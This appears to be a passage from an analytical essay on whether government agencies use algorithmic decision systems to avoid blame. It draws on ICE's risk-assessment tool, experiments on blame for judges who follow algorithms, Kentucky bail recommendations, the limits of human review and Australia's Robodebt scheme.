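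The example also assumes the system can't tell the claimants apart. Suppose better data split the same 1,000 people into 800 with a 5 per cent chance of being ineligible and 200 with an 80 per cent chance. With either threshold, the agency now pays the 800 and stops the 200, and makes about 40 errors of each kind. Fear of blame makes no difference, because hardly any cases are in doubt.

The chance of blame may also depend on the number of errors. Eight people who lose a benefit may never hear of one another, but 800 who lose it in the same week probably will, and some of them will call a reporter. A manager who expects this has a reason not to set the threshold very low.

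*Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, discusses several further complications that real agencies face. A model learns from past records, so its estimates go wrong when the labour market changes or when cheats learn which patterns it flags. A group that the model puts at 20 per cent may really be at 10 or 40, and nobody will know if the agency keeps no record of the people it wrongly refused. This is known as the problem of selective labels. Many agencies also lack the staff to act on every case above a threshold, so they take only the highest-ranked ones. An office with investigators for 50 cases will investigate 50, however much harm the errors do. That limit protects claimants only while a person has to do the work, because software can stop a thousand payments as easily as fifty.

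Agencies can also do more than approve or deny a claim. They can pay now and check later, or ask for a payslip before deciding. Hand-coded benefit systems often don't estimate probabilities, but their designers can still reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

### Moving errors without a threshold

Which errors a system makes depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that 100 claimants have lost their payslips and that 80 of them are entitled to the benefit. If the agency has to prove that a claimant is ineligible, it pays all 100 and makes 20 wrongful payments. If claimants have to prove that they are eligible, the agency refuses all 100 on the same evidence and makes 80 wrongful refusals.

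American immigration law puts the burden of proof on the person in custody. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, may release many of them while their cases are pending. But a regulation quoted in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 federal ruling on detention in New York, requires them to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will come to their hearings, so an officer who is unsure of either must detain them.

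A system also needs a rule for claimants who don't answer a letter. Some have something to hide, while others have moved, fallen ill or failed to understand what the agency wanted. If silence ends the payment, the agency will cut off some entitled people, and because its records will show that they failed to respond, the mistake will look like theirs. If the payment continues, a cheat can keep getting paid by ignoring the letter. A second letter or a phone call would reduce both errors, but the agency would have to pay for it.

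Delay can do as much harm as a refusal without being counted as one. ICE arrested Abraham Uzategui, one of the plaintiffs in the New York case, on 18 February 2020. He first saw an immigration judge two weeks later, and the judge gave him until 9 April to prepare a request for bond, which works much like bail. By then he would have been in custody for seven weeks. According to the plaintiffs, immigration judges grant bond to about 40 per cent of the people who get a full bond hearing. A count of final decisions would record each of those releases as a correct result and leave out the weeks in custody.

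The choice of data also affects which errors a system makes. An agency that compares claimants' declared income with tax records will find people who earned more than they declared. It could use the same records to find people who are underpaid, but only if someone writes a program to look for them. Matching can also create errors when the records cover different periods, as they did in Robodebt, which used income averaging to fill the gap.

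Designers also decide when an official has to give reasons. If officials must explain in writing why they paid a claim the software advised refusing, but not when they follow the advice and refuse, then refusing is less work and leaves an auditor less to criticise.

Some of these choices may not be the agency's. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. One described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who take feedback but don't necessarily act on it in good time. Another said that a handful of specialist firms supply the local authority market. A council in this position may not know its scoring system's threshold, let alone be able to change it. The system's errors would then reflect the supplier's default settings, and an investigator would be wrong to attribute them to blame avoidance by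 the council.

### The immigration detention tool

ICE's own risk software shows what happens when an agency changes such settings. ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains that the tool used database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. Based on these two ratings, it recommended release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer either agreed with the recommendation or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision. Reformers hoped that the tool would reduce detention.

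The tool did not work well even at the start. According to HSToday, a government inspector found it ineffective for deciding whom to release, and it made no recommendation in 18 per cent of the 228,095 decisions officers made with it before 2014.

ICE then changed the tool in stages. It judged the software by how often supervisors overrode it, which gave the designers a reason to make its recommendations match what supervisors wanted. Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through a lawsuit and found that ICE had altered the points for certain offences and the cut-offs between risk levels, so that people previously rated low risk were now rated medium (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020). In February 2015, under President Obama, the tool stopped recommending bond. In June 2017, under President Trump, it stopped recommending release.

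Officials and critics disagreed about what the tool could still recommend. The plaintiffs in New York said it could now make only one substantive recommendation, detention without bond. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes an ICE spokesman as saying that it could still advise on bond or refer a case to an officer. The difference hardly mattered in New York, because almost nobody got bond. The first two rows below come from an analysis of ICE's records that Hellerstein relied on, and the third comes from Newsday's report of a later ruling in the same case.

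| Decisions by ICE's New York office | Released | Given bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Before the 2017 change, the office held without bond 53 per cent (465 of 874) of the people the tool rated as low risks on both counts. Afterwards it held more than 96 per cent of them without bond (310 of 322). The tool still rated these people as low risks, but it no longer recommended release on that basis.

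Civil liberties lawyers sued in February 2020. ICE denied having a policy against release and said its officers considered every case individually. It pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people its New York office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or a pending criminal charge. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not claimed this share jumped in 2017, so the share could not explain a sudden change. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from treating requests for release more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017.

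The order did not restore releases. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* describes how the plaintiffs soon accused ICE of continuing to use the altered tool. A March 2022 settlement required officers to consider release in every case it covered and to document each assessment, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that sued. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to draw up a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for every day it failed to comply.

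This is good evidence for the third premise, since the agency stopped its software from recommending release and people rated a low danger to the public stayed in custody. But the software was probably not the main cause. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors had begun to reject the tool's advice months before the change. For people rated a low danger, the share of recommendations they overrode rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May, and fell after the change. With the new version, officers no longer had to explain why they had become stricter.

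The case offers much less support for the second premise, that agencies do such things to avoid blame. ICE said it had removed the option in order to comply with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The president had promised voters more detention, so this looks like an agency carrying out a policy that its leaders were proud of. ICE denied the policy in court, but it had a legal reason to, because the law required individual decisions. The executive order can't explain everything, because Joe Biden was president for nearly all of the last period in the table, although the office may by then have been arresting a different mix of people.

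Scrutiny of releases may have played some part in ICE's decision to remove the release option. A 2024 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, came seven years after that decision, so it can't have caused it, but it does show officers that auditors may criticize a release for poor documentation. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people over two years, and ICE released 11,754 of them anyway. Of the 266 files the auditors sampled, 190 lacked a sufficient justification for the release. The auditors also found that officers had not assessed 33 per cent of detained people at all.

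ICE has since shown that it can do without the software. In July 2025 the government adopted a new reading of a 1996 law, under which officials must detain almost any immigrant without legal status, with no chance of bond, however long the person has lived in the country. The policy makes a risk rating irrelevant for the people it covers. Because the government declared the policy openly, it was far easier to challenge than a setting inside a risk tool. More than 500 federal judges have ruled against it in some 20,000 cases (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026). Nine of the eleven federal appeals courts that considered it also rejected it. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute, in the case of a Brazilian man who had entered the country in 2005 (Roll Call, *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices*, 2026).

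### Not automating

An agency that is afraid of a failed AI system can also decide not to have one, in which case its caseworkers will go on making their own mistakes. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that administrators should compare a tool with the people it would replace, who get tired, hold prejudices and disagree with one another. Decisions on American disability benefits, for example, differ markedly from one official to the next. Coglianese and Lai also cite an estimate that algorithms could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime. The estimate is hypothetical and was not tested in a court, but if it is even roughly right, courts that rely on judges alone are jailing many people needlessly.

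A manager is unlikely to be blamed for not buying software, even if it would have reduced errors. Suppose caseworkers make 100 errors in every 1,000 cases and a well-tested tool would make 60. If a tenth of the caseworkers' errors are traced to the manager now, and half of the tool's errors would be, buying the tool raises the number the manager can expect to answer for from 10 to 30. A manager who wants to avoid blame will therefore keep the caseworkers, and the public will face 40 more errors per 1,000 cases than it would with the tool.

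Backlogs hide harm in a similar way. If 600 claims arrive each week and the staff can decide 500, after a year 5,200 people are waiting and a new claimant joins a queue of more than ten weeks. The agency has refused none of them. Software that cleared the simple claims might shorten the queue, but its wrong decisions would be traceable to particular people and dates, unlike the harm caused by waiting.

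If fear of visible failure can explain both why one agency automates and why another refuses to, it can't predict which an agency will do. A more specific claim would be that agencies under one-sided scrutiny avoid tools whose mistakes would be conspicuous and readily adopt tools whose mistakes would be scattered, even if the first kind is more accurate. To test this, researchers would have to compare the tools agencies bought with those they turned down, but rejected proposals seldom leave a public record.

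Recent evidence from Britain does not suggest that fear is keeping agencies away from AI in general. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, in which 95 per cent of councils were using or exploring generative AI. They describe a national government that promotes AI in public services and councils under severe financial pressure. Those are simpler explanations for adoption than a wish to hide errors. But "using or exploring" covers many uses, including software that takes meeting minutes, and a council willing to use such software may still be afraid to automate decisions about children with special needs. Neither the survey figure nor the interviews measured how much managers feared failure.

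The interviews suggest that official caution can coexist with unofficial use. National guidance told civil servants never to put personal data into generative AI tools, yet participants described council staff who secretly pasted sensitive case notes into ChatGPT. One participant reported that the number of people reaching ChatGPT through a council's network had grown by more than a thousand a month. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues, without new data, that agencies with unclear lines of responsibility tend to swing between too little use of AI and uncontrolled experiments. In these councils, both may be happening at once. If a caseworker privately asks a chatbot about a family and then writes the decision in her own name, the file will look like ordinary human judgement, and anyone who later finds a mistake in it won't know that software was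 involved.

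## Whether using an algorithm takes blame off officials

Secretly consulting a chatbot doesn't protect a caseworker from blame, because nobody can blame software they don't know about. With an official system, she can point to the score in the file and say she followed it. The fourth premise, that automation makes errors harder to attribute, depends partly on whether the public accepts this excuse. Officials' expectations of whether the public will accept it also matter, even if mistaken, because agencies choose systems based on them.

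The legal scholar Harry Surden explained the reasoning from a judge's point of view. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and he commits a crime, critics can point to the score she ignored. If she follows the score, she can cite it in her defence. One would therefore expect officials to be blamed less for a wrong decision when an algorithm recommended it, and more when the algorithm recommended against it.

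### A drunk driver on probation

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested both predictions in two preregistered studies. Every participant read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, after which the man drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had given advice, which the judge either followed or overruled. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed each party.

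The first study used two samples of Americans, of 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants put more blame on a judge who had followed the algorithm, by about 9 per cent of the scale, and on one who had overruled it, by about 6 per cent. They blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but didn't blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software. All these effects were small, and they made no difference to whether participants would vote for the judge. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that using the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame.

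People may blame a judge more for following an algorithm because they expect her to decide for herself. In the second study, participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say she should have relied on her own judgement, and those who said so blamed her more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief explains about two thirds of the small increase in blame, though they warn that such estimates are fragile. Surden's fear about overruling the algorithm was correct for some participants. Those with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overruled it about 33 per cent more than those with the least trust did. A judge who answers to professional reviewers may therefore have more reason to follow the algorithm than one who answers to voters.

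The story tests blame for a visible failure, a death after a lenient decision. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite mistake in the same way, because nobody can show that a man kept in prison would have stayed sober if released.

### Agencies in the Netherlands and China

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, which compared how much responsibility they assigned to a public organisation when an algorithm discriminated and when a human did. Participants did not hold the organisation to a lower standard when an algorithm was at fault. But they considered it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed outside.

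This gives agencies a reason to buy software rather than write it. A supplier gives the public someone else to blame, and its trade secrets can prevent outsiders from learning what went wrong. The agency still chooses to use the system on people, though, so it should arguably be just as accountable as if it had written the software. Agencies also have other reasons to buy, and many have no engineers, so an agency may gain some protection from blame without seeking it. An agency can also respond to a scandal by dropping the supplier. Ozer and colleagues mention that, as public scrutiny grew, several American jurisdictions ended or declined contracts with the makers of COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk, and PredPol, which is used to decide where police patrol.

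In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less if AI had made the decision, or had helped an official make it, than if a human had decided. They blamed the authorities more when they had information about how deserving the victim was. If this second result holds elsewhere, an agency may attract less blame for errors that affect people the public knows nothing about, whether or not it uses AI.

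*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese participants, asked about AI in welfare decisions, regarded humans as more legitimate than AI systems in the process of holding someone to account. The Chinese result therefore doesn't mean that people there want software to be held accountable for decisions.

### Why the results differ

Motive may explain part of the difference. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of companies that discriminated between men and women in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. The judge in the American experiment has no bad motive in any version of the story, so using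 an algorithm can't clear her of one. A Chinese official who makes an error may look careless or corrupt, and using software could remove that suspicion.

But this explanation doesn't easily fit the Dutch result. Prejudice is the obvious explanation when an official discriminates, so using an algorithm should have helped the agency a good deal. Perhaps people expect more of a public body than of a company. The Dutch had also recently experienced the childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. A Dutch data archive's entry for *On accountability of public agencies* seems to describe the same survey and dates it to March and April 2023, when many participants would have remembered the scandal.

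The way researchers ask about blame also matters. Ozer and colleagues had participants rate the judge and the algorithm separately, so they could blame one without excusing the other. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which participants had to divide the blame. They tended to assign less of it to the company when the researcher had made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Outside experiments, a newspaper can condemn both a minister and a software firm, but if a court splits damages between the ministry and the firm, the ministry pays less when the firm pays more.

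Nobody seems to have tested the same story on people in several countries, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to nationality. The American and Dutch results should carry more weight for the benefit systems examined later, because most of these are in democracies with a critical press. Those results suggest that automation doesn't excuse an agency once the public knows what happened.

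Some failures of automated systems damage a government's reputation more than others. For *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (2021), Schiff, Schiff and Pierson had 1,460 American adults read about software that officials used in child welfare or criminal justice. Some versions mentioned that the software was biased, that officials could not see how it reached its recommendations, or that the people affected had little human contact. Bias lowered opinions of the government by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average respondent below roughly 63 per cent of the others. Lack of transparency lowered them by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They report no comparable damage from the loss of human contact. Liberals and conservatives reacted alike, and people minded even when the system did not affect them personally.

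An agency that can't explain its software loses public esteem, but explaining it may not reduce the blame for a particular harm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developers and users about as much when the system was explainable as when it wasn't. People blamed developers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful, but their view of the outcome hardly changed how they judged the AI.

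The researchers told participants that something had gone wrong and what part the software had played. These experiments tested whether people blame an official for a mistake they know about, and mostly found that they do. They did not test whether a claimant whose benefit has stopped can find out that software was involved, that it made a mistake and who installed it. An agency that wants to avoid blame gains much more if people can't find these things out than if they do and forgive the agency.

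### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

How officials behave is a better guide to what they expect than the opinions of survey participants. The best evidence comes from judges in Kentucky, who have used a risk score in bail decisions since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police there arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

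From March 2011, the software scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and showed the judge whether the risk of a new arrest or a missed hearing was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk (scores below 14). Judges could override this by giving a court officer a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the software calculated the score.

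Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate two ways an algorithm might influence a judge. It might give her information about the defendant, or it might reduce the consequences she faces for a mistake. Since the risk levels were already available, a recommendation based on them gave her no new information. If only information mattered, her decisions should have stayed the same.

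In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone without bail suffers a loss of reputation, c_m, if the defendant misbehaves, which happens with probability p_m. If she demands money, the defendant stays in jail with probability p_d, in which case she suffers a loss of c_d. She demands money when p_d × c_d is less than p_m × c_m. Suppose p_d is 0.5, c_d is 2 and c_m is 10 (these numbers are invented). Her expected loss from demanding money is 1, so she demands it when the risk of misbehaviour is above 10 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves her loss from a visible mistake, c_m falls to 5 and her threshold rises to 20 per cent. She now releases defendants whose risk is between 10 and 20 per cent without bail, although she has learned nothing new about them.

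Under the model's assumptions, nobody criticizes a judge if a defendant pays his bail and then commits a crime, because her strictness looks justified. The anger over the murder suspect in Newark who was out on $150,000 bail shows that this is not always true, but a judge who had asked for no money would surely have been criticized more.

Judges became more lenient. In about 131,000 cases up to June 2013, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent. For defendants just below the cut-off, the recommendation raised the share released without bail by about 6 points, from a base of 16 per cent.

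The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges may have been seeing new information. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone made release without bail 30 to 40 per cent more common near the cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk without software.

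This shows that recommendations change decisions, but not why. Albright favors the explanation that judges expected the legislature to take some of the blame, but the direct evidence for that is anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man given a low bail that did not fit his risk assessment killed someone. Kentucky's judges may instead have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may not have wanted to keep giving reasons. In another version of the paper's abstract, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

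If the blame explanation is right, protecting judges from blame did some good in Kentucky. They had been under one-sided pressure to demand money bail, and the recommendation relieved some of it, presumably sparing some people a needless stay in jail. The effect depends on which decision the software recommends. Albright cites Hausman's finding that releases from immigration detention fell by half after ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release. ICE changed its risk ratings at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not have caused the whole drop.

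The protection from blame also had limits. Kentucky's judges still required money bail in about half of the cases in which the law advised against it. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 per cent, although following every recommendation would have raised it to 100 per cent. This rise is smaller than the one Albright found, probably because some of the people newly released without bail would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway.

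Judges can also use a score to defend decisions they wanted to make anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They faced public scrutiny and pressure to clear heavy caseloads, protect the public and follow the law. If a judge mentions a high score when she jails one person and ignores a low score when she jails another, the software makes the first decision look more objective even though it influenced neither.

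### What officials say about it

Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, expected officials to value software as protection from blame. They studied Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, because it was a leader in using such tools. The county adopted COMPAS in 2009 and later used it in plea negotiations and sentencing. They also thought officials would especially want this protection in criminal justice, where mistakes can endanger the public and get a lot of publicity.

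The people Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed talked mainly about uncertainty. One compared sentencing without the tool to throwing darts at a board. Officials said that low scores had helped them keep people out of jail or off probation, and had shortened arguments between prosecutors and defence lawyers. None of them described the tool as a defence against criticism. Hartmann and Wenzelburger concluded that the chance to shift blame mattered much less to the officials than the information the tool gave them.

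This is weak evidence that blame played no part. The researchers held only six interviews and did not ask about blame directly because the subject was sensitive. They acknowledge that interviewees may not have wanted to raise it. Some answers are also ambiguous. One official said that using the tool let you say "with a clear conscience" that you had used the information available to you. That could be about doing the job properly, but an official could also say it in their own defence at an inquiry. Another said that judges now ask whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer without one needs a good reason. Once a tool becomes routine, people have to justify not using it, and they may use it for that reason without ever thinking of the public.

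By contrast, the staff who felt most accountable at Chile's Institute of Social Services favoured the software that automates its decisions about who qualifies for pensions and other benefits. Galdames (2023) interviewed staff at several levels of the institute for a master's thesis, *Of rules and trust*, and had expected this group to be the most wary of the software, since they might have to answer for a decision they had not made and could not explain.

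One possible reason is that they saw the software as protection from blame. Galdames found blame avoidance within the institute, and linked it to officials' reduced discretion, the software's opacity and confusion over who had authority over it. But the thesis also suggests a more innocent explanation, that officials trusted the system because they knew it was evaluated and audited. Stricter accountability should encourage officials to use software that works if their trust comes from audits, but to use any software they can blame if they want protection. A small set of interviews in one institution isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

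A larger study, *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI* (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026), includes two experiments in a survey of municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland. In the first, officials choose between systems that differ in fairness, accountability, job losses and the protection they offer from blame. The second tests whether officials prefer to hand a decision to AI when the decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash. The researchers were still collecting data when they submitted the abstract for a conference in April 2026, and they do not appear to have published results since. The second experiment addresses the fourth premise more directly than any of the completed studies, because its participants are the officials who would delegate such decisions.

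### The person who signs

Many governments require a person to approve what the software recommends. This puts a name on every decision, which may make it harder to blame the software, but the name usually belongs to a junior official who did not choose it and may not be able to change it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The American experiment makes this idea more plausible, because participants blamed the judge who made the final decision, whatever the algorithm had advised. If people reliably blame whoever makes the final decision, a senior manager can benefit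 from ensuring that a caseworker always makes it.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that created it to front-line staff. Green proposed that agencies should have to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned human oversight works.

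A reviewer's signature can be meaningless simply because she had too little time to check the decision. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong. Checking a claim properly takes 40 minutes, but the agency allows its reviewer an average of five. That gives her 5,000 minutes, enough to check 125 claims. If she picks them at random, she will find about ten of the errors and sign off on the other 70. An investigator who later opens one of those 70 files will see that a human approved it, and may never ask who set the five-minute limit.

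Review can still catch serious errors. A British public-sector worker interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she noticed that it contained something completely different from what she had found. Had she missed it, the interviewee said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. The social worker presumably knew the case, and could compare the summary with the original and correct it herself. Even a conscientious clerk cannot check a risk score this way if she sees only the score and a name.

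Officials who are allowed to overrule an algorithm may not do it well. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises research on bail decisions in an American city between 2016 and 2020, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could depart from them. Only a small fraction of the judges did better than the algorithm. Giving every judge more freedom to overrule it would therefore probably have increased errors, though the few who did better may have noticed things about defendants that the software missed.

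Reviewers may also be more careful after a scandal. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) worried that decision-makers would follow an algorithm more readily when its advice matched a stereotype about a group. They found no such pattern among 1,345 Dutch civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased software. If so, publicity about wrongful refusals improved how officials used algorithms, at least for a while.

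An agency cannot judge its reviewers by how often they overrule the software, because if they change one decision in a thousand, the software may be excellent or they may be signing without reading. The agency could test them by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they send back.

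## Robodebt in Australia

Under Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, removed most of the human checking that used to happen before a computer match became a debt. From 2015 to 2019, it used income averaging to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former claimants. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. An anti-corruption inquiry began in 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. Both inquiries questioned the officials involved and read their emails, so the evidence of what the people who built and defended the system wanted and feared is unusually good.

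### From a tax record to a debt

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years. If employers had reported more income than a claimant had declared, an officer could open the file, contact the claimant and, if that did not explain the difference, ask the employers for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, choosing those that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. The government planned 866,857 reviews for Robodebt, covering three past financial years.

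In the new process, a computer compared the two records and DHS wrote to ask the claimant to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period of employment, which was often given as the whole financial year. Michigan's unemployment agency took a similar shortcut. Averaging did not fit Australian law, which bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. When the averaged income was too high for the benefit DHS had paid, the system recorded a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty. DHS then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

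Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These rules are simpler than the real ones.) A woman works from July to December, earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In January she becomes a student. She earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, reports this correctly and receives the $6,500 she is entitled to.

Her tax record shows $20,800 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $800 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by $350. The system calculates that DHS overpaid her by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on the benefit, or $4,550 in total. With the penalty, she owes $5,005.

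Now suppose a man had the same job and claimed the benefit from July to December while hiding his wages. He was entitled to nothing and received $6,500, but averaging gives him the same $4,550 debt as the student. Averaging discarded the dates that distinguish the two, so it could charge a person who owed nothing while undercharging another. A lower threshold would trade one of these errors for the other, whereas averaging could cause both, and its benefit to DHS was that it was cheaper.

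Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in nearly the same position as the student. She worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a study allowance, but DHS averaged her wages over the full twelve months.

Fluctuating incomes were normal among recipients who worked. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* summarises the results. Among recipients with earnings, under 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and for the student payment Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Of the recipients whose incomes were not stable, more than 80 per cent had periods when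 their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Australian governments had encouraged this pattern for decades, making more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 that rewarded claimants for taking part-time and casual work.

### The letter

The scheme also moved the burden of proof to claimants, who had to show that DHS hadn't overpaid them up to five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some claimants didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare.

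DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could expect the system to average the income of most recipients. Some had moved house since claiming and never saw the letter. Others logged on and confirmed a correct total for the year, without any warning that the system would then spread it over months when they had not worked. By 27 January 2017 DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

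### How many people

Estimates of the number of victims differ, mainly because they count different groups. The most reliable figure is the roughly 381,000 people to whom the government refunded $746 million, but it leaves out anyone who had not yet paid when the government cancelled their debt. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps counting those people and others who had to answer a letter but ended up with no debt. The 125,000 people in the latest compensation settlement are only those who registered for it.

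These figures don't show how many debts were false. The government cancelled $1.751 billion of debts because averaging could not lawfully prove them, but some of the people affected had probably been overpaid. Whiteford's figures suggest that very few of the averaged amounts could have been right, but even after a royal commission, nobody knows how many people owed nothing.

### How the harm stayed hidden

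In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, was briefed in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that the two departments should develop the plan further.

A week later a senior DHS manager, Mark Withnell, told two DSS officials that a revised plan would not use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that he knew this was false and had a subordinate make cosmetic changes to the text. The proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee did not mention averaging. It said the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how DHS assessed income. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 proposals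 in the social services budget.

The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so claimants could see that their own debt was wrong but not that DHS had made the same mistake with everyone else. Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017 but thought then that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that". The method was a single division, and any expert could have criticised it quickly if DHS had published it.

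The suffering soon became public. In September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and by December newspapers and social media were full of stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts. There were reports of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. Yet the scheme continued for almost three more years, because the government kept individual complaints from leading to an accepted finding that the method was unlawful.

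In the media, ministers attacked those who complained, maintained that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving, and insisted that the system had not changed. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, adds that DHS used individual complaints to repeat its own favourable account.

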